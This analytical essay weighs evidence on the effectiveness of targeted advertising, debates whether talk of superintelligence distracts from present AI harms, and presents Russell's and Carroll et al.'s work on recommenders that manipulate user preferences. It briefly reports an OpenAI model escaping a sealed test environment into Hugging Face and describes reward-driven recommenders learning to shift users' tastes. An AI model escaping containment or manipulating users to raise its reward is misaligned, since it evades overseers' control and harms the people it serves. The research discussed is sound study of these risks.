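The Becker Friedman Institute's *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022), a research summary from the University of Chicago, describes limits on data sharing as harmful to advertisers, who get less for their money, and to users, who see less relevant ads. In one example, someone buys a pair of shoes, and Facebook's software judges that another person has similar tastes and shows that person an ad for them. Such targeting is especially useful to sellers of unusual products. A company that makes scissors for left-handed people would waste nine-tenths of its money on a television commercial.

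Defenders of tracking also argue that it pays for things people get free. Garrett Johnson, a marketing professor at Boston University, says in the university's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* that he leans towards clicking "accept" when a website asks to track him, because this helps the publishers he cares about at what he sees as little risk to himself.

The defenders' argument depends on targeting being effective. If it did nothing, the scissors company would gain nothing from it and websites could give it up without losing revenue. They therefore agree with Zuboff, against Doctorow, that targeting works, although they defend the practice she condemns.

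### What targeting is worth to advertisers

It is surprisingly hard to find out whether an ad works. If a platform shows boot ads to people who were about to buy boots, many of them will buy a pair, and the ad will look effective. To learn what the ad caused, researchers have to withhold it at random from some of the people who would have seen it and compare the two groups.

Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, studied more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. They focused on "off-site" data, which Meta collects from other companies' websites and apps. For example, a shop can install a small piece of code, called a pixel, that reports purchases to Meta. Meta uses these reports to identify what sort of person tends to buy, then shows the shop's ads to similar people.

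Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2023) explain the design in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers*, a presentation of an earlier version of the study. They took ads already running with off-site data and, for a small share of the traffic, switched the software to looking for people likely to click, a behaviour Meta can observe on its own services. Under both methods, they randomly withheld the ad from some users, who instead saw the ad that had come second in the auction.

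The median cost of gaining one extra customer rose from $38.16 with off-site data to $49.93 without it, an increase of 31%.

These customers would not have bought from the advertiser without seeing the ad, so Doctorow's suggestion that the whole business might rest on a delusion looks wrong, at least for the typical advertiser on Meta. But results varied widely. In the 2023 version, a tenth of advertisers gained fewer than five customers per $1,000, and another tenth gained about 190 or more.

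Two of the four researchers worked for Meta, which has an interest in the result. Ads aimed at likely clickers still use everything Meta knows from its own apps, so the 31% reflects only the value of off-site data. An experiment that removed all personal data might find a larger loss. On the other hand, the researchers changed only a little of the traffic. If every advertiser lost off-site data at once, ad prices might fall, and Meta might invent a replacement for the data.

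Apple's 2021 rule requiring iPhone apps to ask permission for tracking came closer to a market-wide change. Aridor, Che and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* that click-through rates fell by 37% on the Meta ads that relied most on off-site data. In the later version of the paper (2025), they estimated that affected firms lost 8% to 40% of their revenue, by comparing online shops that depended heavily on Meta with shops that depended on it less. Small shops bore most of the loss, which supports the defenders' claim about niche sellers.

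These figures do not show that people bought less, because someone who no longer saw a small shop's ad for a lamp may have bought one from a bigger shop. Targeting can determine which company survives while having little effect on how much people spend.

### Two buyers in 10,000, or three

Suppose a shop pays $100 to show an ad to 10,000 people and makes $40 on each sale. Without personal data, two people buy, and the shop loses $20. With personal data, three people buy, and the shop makes $20. The data has raised sales by 50% and turned a loss into a profit, but it has changed the behaviour of only one of the 10,000 people.

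The numbers in this example are invented but close to real ones. If ad space on Meta cost $10 per thousand views with or without off-site data, Wernerfelt and colleagues' results would mean about 2.6 extra customers per 10,000 views with the data and 2.0 without it. The data would add one customer for roughly every 16,000 views.

Zuboff and Doctorow can both describe the same result correctly. Zuboff can cite the 50%, which explains why companies collect so much data, while Doctorow can cite the one person. He writes that tripling a purchase rate is less impressive than it sounds when the rate starts far below 1% and stays below 1%.

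Zuboff's explanation of why companies behave as they do depends only on the percentage gain from targeting, so it still holds. Her claim that companies are taking away people's power to govern themselves is weaker, because it depends on how often targeting changes what a given person does, and that happens only one time in 10,000.

Zuboff could reply that small effects add up. One in 10,000 of Meta's 3.58 billion daily users is 358,000 people, and each user sees far more than one ad. Someone who saw 10,000 ads in a year, each with the same slight advantage, would make about one purchase that year because of the data. That estimate is probably too high because the ads compete for the same money, as Lucas points out. For example, a person who has just bought boots is less likely to buy a coat.

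The experiments also cannot show directly whether the third buyer already wanted the product or was talked into buying it by the ad. For indirect evidence, Wernerfelt and colleagues checked what people bought six months later and found that gaining a long-term customer cost 16% more without off-site data. People who come back have usually not been tricked, so this suggests that many of the extra sales were good matches. It is only a hint, because some people came back because the shop kept advertising to them, and an average across many thousands of advertisers is weak evidence about the few who sell something harmful.

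Sales are also weak evidence about politics. A person might buy socks on a whim and still have voted for the same party for thirty years. If targeted messages changed one vote in 10,000, they would change 1,000 votes in an electorate of ten million, enough to decide only a very close election. Doctorow thinks that campaigns to replace true beliefs with false ones have small and temporary effects. Zuboff cites Facebook's experiments on voting and mood against this view, but they are mainly evidence about control over what people see. A platform can have that control without knowing much about any individual user, which is closer to Doctorow's idea of dominance than to Zuboff's idea of prediction.

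### Whether free websites depend on tracking

Tracking may help advertisers but do little to fund free content. An advertiser may pay much more for a targeted ad while the companies that run the auctions keep most of the difference.

Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers’ Revenues*, studied millions of ads that a large media company sold in one week. They compared visitors who had a cookie, the small file that lets ad networks recognise a browser from one site to the next, with visitors who did not. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, they found that a cookie raised the company's revenue by only about 4%, or eight cents per thousand ads.

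This figure strongly supports privacy campaigners' case, but later evidence makes it hard to rely on. Visitors in that sample had or lacked cookies for their own reasons, so the two groups may have differed in ways that statistical adjustment did not remove. Google, which makes its money from online ads, points out that most earlier research found much larger losses. It cites one estimate that visitors without cookies bring in 37.5% to 66% less revenue than visitors with them, depending on how old those cookies are.

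In *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, Johnson, Zhengrong Gu and Shunto Kobayashi analysed an experiment in which Google randomly assigned Chrome users to keep cookies, lose them or get a substitute called Privacy Sandbox, which shared less detail about a person's browsing. The data covered 200 million ad views, about 60 million users and more than 5,000 publishers. Without cookies, publishers' revenue fell by about 35%, and by about 66% in the European Union. Privacy Sandbox recovered only 4% of the loss. Boston University discloses that the work received money from the Center for Industry Self-Regulation, but random assignment makes it the best measurement of what one visitor's cookie is worth.

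When only some Chrome users lose cookies, advertisers can switch to those who kept theirs, so publishers' losses don't show what they would lose if nobody had cookies. Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues*, looked for this kind of shift after Apple blocked third-party cookies in iPhone browsers in September 2020. Using Android phones as a comparison, they found that the average website earned 1.2% less per ad shown to iPhone users but 3.7% more per ad shown to desktop users, whom advertisers could still track. After they weighted each change by its share of the traffic, the net loss was about 0.2%.

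By the middle of 2021, iPhone ads were earning as much as Android ads again. Kircher and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to an identifier that Google introduced that spring. From May, it let Google's system show personalised ads to almost all iPhone users again. The recovery therefore doesn't show that websites can manage without tracking, because the industry had found another way to recognise people and the privacy protection had failed.

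The findings also call for caution because the websites studied were blogs about subjects like food and parenting. Bigger sites seem to have lost more, and Kircher and colleagues expect news sites to lose more as well. The researchers also had no count of unsold ad spaces.

Their review of other research gives a better idea of what a strict ban might do. The EU's data protection law had little effect on the quantity or quality of what websites published, and researchers detected no effect of Apple's permission rule on app development. Under both measures, companies could still find other ways to target people or other people to target. When YouTube stopped targeted advertising on children's videos, creators made considerably fewer of them. The abolition that Zuboff wants would be more like the YouTube case. The YouTube result is the defenders' strongest evidence, though some parents would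 not consider fewer children's videos a loss.

According to *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, most of the value of tracking to a website comes from having an identifier for the visitor. The visitor's browsing history, which people find more intrusive, adds only a little. Lawmakers could therefore restrict the collection of histories without removing most of that value, but they would have to make sure that companies did not use the identifiers to rebuild the histories.

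### Zuboff's possible reply

Zuboff could accept every number above and still say that her critics have missed the point, because her objection doesn't depend on whether the ads work. From Arse to Elbow's blog post *Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) quotes her objection to "the unilateral taking of human experience", and her examples are people's faces, phones, refrigerators and emotions. The objection would still apply to a company that read somebody's messages and learned nothing useful.

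The same post mentions an alternative Morozov favours, treating the data as common property. In practice this might mean little more than a tax on the companies that collect it. On Zuboff's view, such a tax would give the public a share of the proceeds but would not correct the wrong.

Morozov answers this reply well by pointing out that Zuboff does not object to the early Google, although it also recorded what people did without asking them. If taking the data is wrong in itself, Google was already in the wrong in 1999. If it became wrong only when Google began to sell advertising, then she objects to how the data is used. Morozov concludes that her real subject is behaviour modification, and that she should have named her theory after it.

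Zuboff might say that people who use a search engine can reasonably expect it to learn from their searches, but not to work out that they are pregnant and help a shop act on that. This distinction seems right to me, and most people seem to draw it already. Taking notes is part of a doctor's job, but selling them is not, even if the buyer never finds a use for them.

This defence supports her complaint about consent, and with it the case for rules about what companies may collect and pass on. It gives much less support to her larger claim that companies have acquired a new power over human behaviour. That claim would need evidence of people doing things they would not otherwise have done, far more often than once in 10,000 views.

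## The case that talk of superintelligence crowds out present harms

Even if targeting rarely changes what people do, platforms take data without real consent. Some critics of AI safety think such harms get too little scrutiny because journalists, officials and donors are focused on a disaster that may never come. Most of these critics study AI broadly rather than advertising in particular, and many of their examples come from policing, warehouses and hiring.

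### The argument in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). The letter angered researchers who worked on harms AI was already causing and thought it gave too much weight to speculation.

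Geoffrey Hinton left Google soon afterwards and began to warn the public about AI. Meredith Whittaker, who had left Google in 2019 after organising staff against a military contract, now ran the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. She told Fast Company that Hinton had not supported Timnit Gebru and others when they were risking their careers to restrain the same companies. Hasnain's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* reposted another part of the interview, in which she responded to Hinton's remark on CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker found this stunning, because the harms Gebru studied were already happening, mostly to people with little power.

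In June 2023, days after hundreds of executives and experts signed the statement on extinction risk, Whittaker said that such predictions overshadow existing harms. In the same interview, she warned that the technology industry had too much influence over attempts to regulate it (Malay Mail, 2023). Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said that month that science fiction was distracting people from problems they could start solving immediately.

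The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It adds that this idea lets a small, fairly uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a response to the editorial, quotes its verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

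That October, Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, made the more specific claim that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and lawmakers' attention from the existing ones. In February 2024, Scientific American printed *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender. The article blames company laboratories for publishing poor research that directs regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

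These statements were mostly short interviews and opinion pieces, and none included measurements of attention before and after. The people making them had often spent years trying to interest governments in their own subject, so they were well placed to notice a change, but they were also the people most likely to feel overlooked.

### Newer versions, from 2025 and 2026

Mohamed El Louadi, an academic at the University of Tunis, connects the argument to Zuboff. His *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the fear of extinction "an ideological distraction from the ongoing consolidation of surveillance capitalism". He expects the fear to lead governments to spend effort on rules for a machine that doesn't exist, let large companies escape privacy and competition law by posing as the only credible experts on safety, and persuade the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

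He also describes the AI boom of 2025 as a "surveillance bubble". He writes that investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion despite its heavy losses because they expected it to gain exclusive access to data about the behaviour of billions of people.

El Louadi's evidence for this is weak. He cites an interview with Zuboff in Philonomist, an interview with Whittaker in the Guardian, and a speech at Web Summit in Lisbon that supplies his most dramatic quotation from Whittaker, but searches turn up none of them. He also credits Zuboff with the phrase "epistemic extortion" without saying where she used it. Until someone finds the originals, these words can't be reliably attributed to Whittaker or Zuboff. Whittaker has made the general connection between AI and surveillance. *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, a blog post about her interview with Slate, quotes her saying that companies train AI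 on data "gathered through surveillance, or some variant of the surveillance business model". But El Louadi presents Zuboff as repeatedly making the displacement claim, and she doesn't make it in her main papers.

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, published *The Politics Of Superintelligence* in the magazine Noema in December 2025. The essay traces the idea of superintelligence from Cold War strategists to Silicon Valley and argues that it now helps companies avoid accountability. O'Sullivan thinks the idea also makes surveillance look like a future problem. People debate what would happen if a superintelligent machine monitored everyone, while police forces and border agencies already use AI to monitor many people.

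Geoff Mulgan, a former adviser to Tony Blair, thinks the distraction is deliberate. In *The AI distraction machine* (2026), he lists seven moves that he says technology companies use to avoid regulation: distract, amplify, mystify, feint, co-opt, threaten and block. "Amplify" means talking about existential risk every few years, which fills the news and keeps journalists and politicians from thinking about facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright. "Distract" includes funding university ethics centres and testing the safety of AI models instead of passing laws.

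Another burst of coverage followed in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic. That month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious, because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But the timing also counts against her argument, because that opposition had grown during three years of loud warnings about extinction. The warnings had plainly not stopped people from caring about what AI was doing in their own towns and schools.

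Philip Ball, a science writer, is more generous about motives. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that many of the people giving warnings believe them. He cites Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy at University College London, who thinks claims about extinction can create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. This is a better argument than Mulgan's because sincere warnings take up as much news coverage as cynical ones, so it doesn't depend on proving a plot.

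### How talk might crowd out action

The simplest explanation is that attention is finite. O'Sullivan writes that every moment spent debating how to control imaginary machines is a moment not spent on harms that affect millions today. A researcher could test this with a sudden burst of extinction news unrelated to privacy, such as the one in September 2026. If O'Sullivan is right, the reporters who covered it would have written fewer stories than usual about how platforms use data. The researcher would also need to check whether they wrote those stories a month later, because delaying a story does much less damage than dropping it.

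Another explanation is that warning of catastrophe gives executives influence over governments. O'Sullivan says that executives who give such warnings have cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", the only people who understand the danger well enough to manage it. A government that depends on a company's advice about extinction may hesitate to fine it over location tracking. Comparing Google and Meta provides a rough test, because Google's Demis Hassabis has long warned about the risks, whereas Meta's leaders have more often played them down. If warnings protect companies from regulators, regulators should have been gentler with Google than with Meta over similar misuse of data. But two companies are a tiny sample, and they differ in many other ways. Better evidence would be minutes or testimony in which officials gave a company's safety work as a reason to leave its other business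 alone.

Lawmakers could also write rules that miss the harm altogether. O'Sullivan's example is the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in 2023. It discusses civil rights, competition and labour, but its strongest obligations fall on large general-purpose models and on future systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Software that ranks posts or chooses ads can affect billions of people without reaching such a threshold. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp add that companies have little to lose from a focus on the far future, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone.

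Rules for future systems do not necessarily replace rules for present harms. O'Sullivan himself notes that the EU's AI Act regulates present harms as well as powerful models. Stronger evidence of crowding out would be a draft law that lost its limits on profiling as legislators added provisions about catastrophe, or a privacy bill that stalled because its sponsors had moved on to AI.

Present harms can also look trivial beside extinction. Müller and Spielkamp blame reasoning that multiplies the size of a disaster by its probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a policy that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future people from living, and those people count equally, the same policy is worth another million lives. By this measure, a law against selling location data is worth far less.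 It protects people's rights and dignity, which are hard to express as a number of lives saved and so may be left out of the calculation.

Hinton's remark about Gebru is a small example of the same ranking. If that ranking influences decisions, we would expect people to rate present harms as less serious after reading about extinction, and officials or foundations to cite the relative size of the risks when they turn down work on privacy. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment found no such drop in concern among ordinary readers. Grantmakers may respond differently, because their job is to rank things.

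Nature's argument about an arms race also implies that politicians will cite competition with other countries as a reason to reject limits on technology companies. Ball adds that if people talk about AI as though it were a force of nature, they may forget to ask which company was careless. In 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a supposedly sealed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Many reports said that the model had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Researchers could test Ball's point by counting how often news reports of such incidents name the company's decisions as a cause.

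Lobbying is an alternative to all of these explanations. Five of Mulgan's seven moves don't require any mention of extinction. He estimates that around 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, and that Alphabet and Meta each have nearly 90 federal lobbyists. Whittaker said at *The Futurist Summit* that Congress had failed to pass a federal privacy law for more than 20 years and that technology companies were spending billions on lobbying. Most of those years came before politicians had heard much about superintelligence. Talk of extinction could have made things worse after 2023, but it can't be the main reason the United States had no such law by then.

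### Meta's use of the argument

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Nick Clegg of Meta called it worthwhile but said that "proximate challenges" should not be "crowded out by a lot of speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" (The New Daily, 2023). According to Concordia's *A Conversation with Sir Nick Clegg, President of Global Affairs of Meta*, he had argued at another event that year that people who spend all their time on a future that hasn't arrived won't fix the problems they have today.

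This is the displacement claim, made by Clegg, a senior executive of Meta, which earns almost all its money from advertising. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) reports that he played down fear of extinction, likening such fears to past "moral panic" about video games and bicycles, and warned against premature regulation. This counts against Mulgan's claim that technology companies promote fear of extinction to protect businesses such as targeted advertising, because Meta would have had more reason than almost anyone to do so.

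Clegg's preferences fit Meta's interests in a different way. Meta was giving its AI models away for others to build on, so strict rules for anyone who developed a powerful model could have hurt it badly. He wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead, which would shift some of the responsibility from the company that made a model to whoever used it. Targeted advertising is also a use of AI, so a government that adopted this approach might have ended up regulating Meta's main business. But the urgent problem Clegg raised, according to The Independent, was the effect of AI-generated content on the elections due in 2024. In those remarks he did not suggest that governments should look harder at how Meta profiles its users.

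Clegg may well be right that the summit crowded out other subjects, since a company can make a true claim because it is useful. But his example shows that the argument can benefit a company as well as its critics. Bristow and colleagues point out that AI companies can call for rules on hypothetical future systems and so avoid rules on the products they already sell. Meta could do the reverse, and use concern about today's problems to resist rules on its future models. A reasonable test of anyone who says present harms should come first is whether they support a specific law to reduce one, especially if it would cost them money.

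### If superintelligence is close

El Louadi spends much of his paper arguing that superintelligence is not coming. He writes that, as of November 2025, AI systems were narrow, none had kept improving itself, and people had made every major advance in their design. He concludes that attention should go to harms people can already observe.

That record went out of date quickly. In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and took on a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. In the Hugging Face incident, even if it was mostly OpenAI's fault, a model got past a barrier its makers had thought was secure. Runaway self-improvement has still not happened. But El Louadi relied heavily on its absence over the previous 60 years, and for nearly all of that time no machine could do useful research on AI. To his credit, he admits that his evidence could not rule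 out faster progress later.

The displacement claim could hold even if he is wrong about all of this. A fire alarm takes nurses away from their patients whether or not there is a fire, though if there is one, the nurses were right to go. Similarly, talk of superintelligence could have taken reporters and civil servants away from work on privacy even if superintelligence is five years away. But the closer it is, the harder it becomes to call this a mistake.

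A critic who accepts that the danger may be real therefore needs better reasons to object, and one is that the talk may achieve nothing. Mulgan says that statements about existential risk have appeared every few years since a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico and have had little effect. If he is right, they have drawn public attention away from present harms without protecting people from future ones, which would be bad even if superintelligence were certain.

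Another possible reason to prioritize present harms is that an extra hour of effort may do more good when the problem is familiar. Legislators know how to ban the sale of location data, for example, while nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a superintelligent machine will be safe. But El Louadi's own ratings suggest that this argument doesn't apply to every present harm. He rates job loss as highly tractable, meaning that effort would do a lot to reduce it. For the concentration of power, the harm closest to the one Zuboff describes, he rates tractability as low. An easier problem also doesn't always deserve priority over a much bigger one.

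The most promising reason is that neglecting present harms could make future ones harder to prevent. Müller and Spielkamp describe how violations of rights could weaken a democracy, which could then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. If platforms damage public debate or capture their regulators, someone who cares only about preventing extinction has reason to care about platforms too. This argument depends on a long chain of causes, and Müller and Spielkamp consider it plausible but don't claim to have shown it.

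Some critics avoid the question of timing. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to private companies having so much power over the future "whether or not it will bring about our extinction". On that view, Zuboff's complaint and the fear of superintelligence are both about who controls powerful technology, so the people who hold them may have less reason to compete.

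### Which present harms the critics name

Whether the critics' argument covers the harms in Zuboff's theory depends on what they think people are being distracted from. The table shows the present harms that several critics list, and whether each includes collecting data about people's behaviour to target advertising.

| Critic | Present harms listed | Data for advertising? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Bender in Scientific American | Wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography | Surveillance, but not advertising |
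| El Louadi, in his table of observable risks | Lost jobs, bias, concentrated power | No, though he discusses it elsewhere |
| O’Sullivan, in his section on the present | Working conditions, surveillance, bias, energy use, damage to democracy and mental health | Names surveillance capitalism once, but mostly discusses feeds |
| Mulgan, under "amplify" | Facial recognition, targeted advertising, copyright abuses | Yes |
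| Lennard, in her summary | Data centres, AI in war | No |
| Ball, in his list of real dangers | Fraud, child abuse images, copyright violations, political deepfakes | No |

Only Mulgan's list includes targeted advertising. El Louadi's omission is the most surprising, because he calls surveillance capitalism the real danger but leaves behavioural data out of his table of risks. O'Sullivan comes closer by discussing feeds that hold people's attention, but his main examples of surveillance involve police, border agencies and governments, not advertisers.

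Other statements of the argument also tend to leave out commercial surveillance. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker warns that far-off calamities can draw attention away from present harms such as bias, exploited workers, abuse images, lost creative work and misinformation. Scientific American's *AI Doesn't Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do* is an exception. It describes, much as Zuboff does, how companies record what people do on their phones and social media and use it to steer them.

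These critics' lists suggest where attention would go if talk of extinction stopped, and most of it might go to data centres, deepfakes and jobs. The lists are short, and several of the critics would probably add behavioural advertising if asked. The more recent lists lean towards harms from AI that generates text and images, which most people had barely heard of when Zuboff published her book in 2019. Chatbots may therefore have done more than talk of superintelligence to push advertising profiles out of the news, and would have done so even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

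## The reply from people who work on future AI risk

People who worry about superintelligence don't usually defend the way platforms treat their users, but most deny that their work hinders efforts to change it. Some also argue that manipulative feeds are an early case of the problem they are trying to solve.

### Whether one worry feeds another

People who work on future AI risk often reply that worries about the same technology reinforce each other. Someone who reads that a company cannot control its AI model may find it easier to believe that the company is careless with personal data. Some measures would also serve both causes. For example, outside inspectors with access to a company's models could check for dangerous abilities and discrimination on the same visit. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment supports this reply for ordinary readers, since stories about extinction did not reduce their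 concern about current harms.

Newsrooms may work differently. Many reporters cover a fixed subject, so a technology reporter who spends a day on runaway AI probably drops another technology story, perhaps one about data brokers. Over time, an editor can move more reporters onto AI, as editors do when a war breaks out, and the added coverage then replaces stories on unrelated subjects. The reply is therefore more convincing about a year of coverage than about a week of it.

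Some defenders of AI safety work also say that hardly anyone uses the distraction argument consistently. Campaigning against hospital infections takes time that could go to reducing waiting lists, but nobody accuses infection campaigners of distracting the public. People make the accusation when two causes belong to opposing camps, as when an opponent of new prisons calls them a distraction from rehabilitation. On this view, the complaint about superintelligence is partly about status, because if governments act on extinction risk, the people who warned of it gain influence and those who dismissed it, such as Timnit Gebru, lose some.

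This may explain why the dispute is so bitter, but it does little to refute the critics. A minister can listen to only so many advisers, so if those who gain influence care less about privacy than those they replace, rivalry between the groups is one way displacement could happen. Many critics also simply think the danger from future AI is imaginary, and so regard any time spent on it as wasted.

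### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues rebuild the critics' case as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment
- technology executives dominate debates on AI policy while calling for self-regulation
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
- political leaders concentrate on laws about future AI.

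The second premise is that, if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues find both premises largely unsupported.

They agree that investment rose. Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. They also accept that executives are prominent, but point out that tobacco and energy executives also had plenty of political influence and generally used it to play risks down.

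The evidence on companies is more anecdotal. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and the company withdrew the feature. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that companies care about immediate harms. The episode shows that Google responds to embarrassment, but not that it cares about harms its users never see.

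They point out that in 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This counts against the idea that extinction risk had taken over the agenda in Sacramento that year, though it doesn't show what legislators did afterwards. Deepfakes are also a separate issue from advertising profiles, so a legislature could pass many deepfake laws without acting on a privacy bill.

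Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum. They rely partly on an analysis by Grunewald that found no fall in interest in current harms. They concede that talk of extinction risk could cause "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might want a company to work on cleaning its training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

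Their reconstruction also leaves out part of the complaint it represents. None of the four effects concerns donors' budgets, researchers' careers or the number of stories a newspaper can print. A critic could drop all four claims and still argue that a foundation moved its grants from privacy to AI safety.

### How likely a disaster has to be

Huw Price, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, answers the *Nature* editorial by defending the attention that extinction risk receives. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

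Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the real chance at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in 10 million per flight. He treats this as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept when the whole species is at stake.

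Price therefore thinks that anyone who wants to set extinction risk aside needs far stronger evidence than someone who wants to investigate it. Criminal courts follow similar reasoning when they let some guilty people go free because convicting the innocent is worse. Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had evidence that strong, given that leading AI researchers take the danger seriously.

An obvious objection is that this rule would let anyone demand anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price replies that people should give weight to experts' warnings, and that the probabilities they give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

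Price's rule is a good reason not to ignore extinction risk, but it does not determine how much attention the risk should get. By the arithmetic that Müller and Spielkamp criticise, a one in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 800 deaths on average. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the coming century at one in ten, which would amount to 800 million deaths if the catastrophe were extinction. Those figures justify very different budgets. Much of the disagreement over attention is therefore about probability, and neither side can settle it by pointing out how bad extinction would be.

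Price's argument could also justify displacement, though he doesn't recommend it. He wants one community of researchers to deal with short-term and long-term risks together, and calls the recent polarisation an unnecessary distraction.

### A feed as a small case of misalignment

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, thinks social media feeds and superintelligence raise the same problem. In *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), he argues that engineers usually build AI by giving a machine a fixed objective and letting it find the best way to achieve it. People can rarely specify everything they want, so the machine's objective differs from theirs, which researchers call misalignment.

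Russell's clearest present-day example is a recommender that maximises clicks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that such systems will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable" in what they click on. He goes further in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, saying that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable and listing the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. A forum post titled *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes the passage at length.

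Zuboff reaches a similar conclusion about business when she writes that the surest way to predict behaviour is to cause it. She describes companies that discover this and act on it, while Russell describes software that could learn to do the same without anyone at the company knowing.

The mechanism has four steps:

1. The recommender shows someone a selection of items, and the person clicks on some of them.
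2. What people see slightly changes what they like, and therefore what they will click on later.
3. The company trains the recommender to maximise clicks over weeks, using reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries different actions and repeats those that bring more reward in the long run.
4. Some tastes produce more clicks than others. Selections that move people towards those tastes earn more over time, so training makes the recommender choose them more often.

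Suppose a woman gets ten recommendations a day. If they are varied, she clicks on four of them, which makes 120 clicks in a 30-day month. If they are all angry political videos, she clicks on only three a day for the first ten days, but by then she has developed a taste for them and clicks on six a day, which makes 150 clicks over the month. A recommender that maximizes clicks over a single day will keep her feed varied, while one that maximizes clicks over a month will show her the angry videos.

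*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) tested this on simulated users. It represented a user's tastes as a vector *u* and each item as a vector *x*, and measured engagement by the product *u·x*, which is higher for items that suit the user better. The chance of choosing an item was proportional to *e* raised to the power *βu·x*, where *β* measures how consistently the user picks what suits them. Choosing between an item that scores 1 and one that scores 0, a user with a *β* of 1 picks the better item 73% of the time, and a user with a *β* of 4 picks it 98% of the time. The paper set *β* higher for some tastes than for others, so the recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards the tastes that made them more predictable.

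The recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users strongly towards one set of tastes, and they ended up enjoying things they would not have enjoyed before. It scored 7.49 for engagement, while one optimised only for the next choice scored 5.71. When the researchers judged the same recommendations by the tastes users had at the start, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the other scored 1.99.

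Carroll and colleagues also tried a remedy. They estimated how people's tastes would have drifted under random recommendations, and penalised the recommender for moving those tastes far from that path or from where they began. The score by original tastes rose to 6.21, while engagement fell to 5.28. They call the loss of engagement slight, but a company that sells advertising would certainly notice a fall of 30% from the unpenalised version.

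### Simulated users and real ones

The simulation shows that the incentive can work as Russell describes, but it can't show that this happens on Instagram or YouTube. Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which a recommender would act on the incentive, and they write that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". CITRIS, a University of California research centre, was less cautious when it publicised the work, announcing that the study had revealed that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences".

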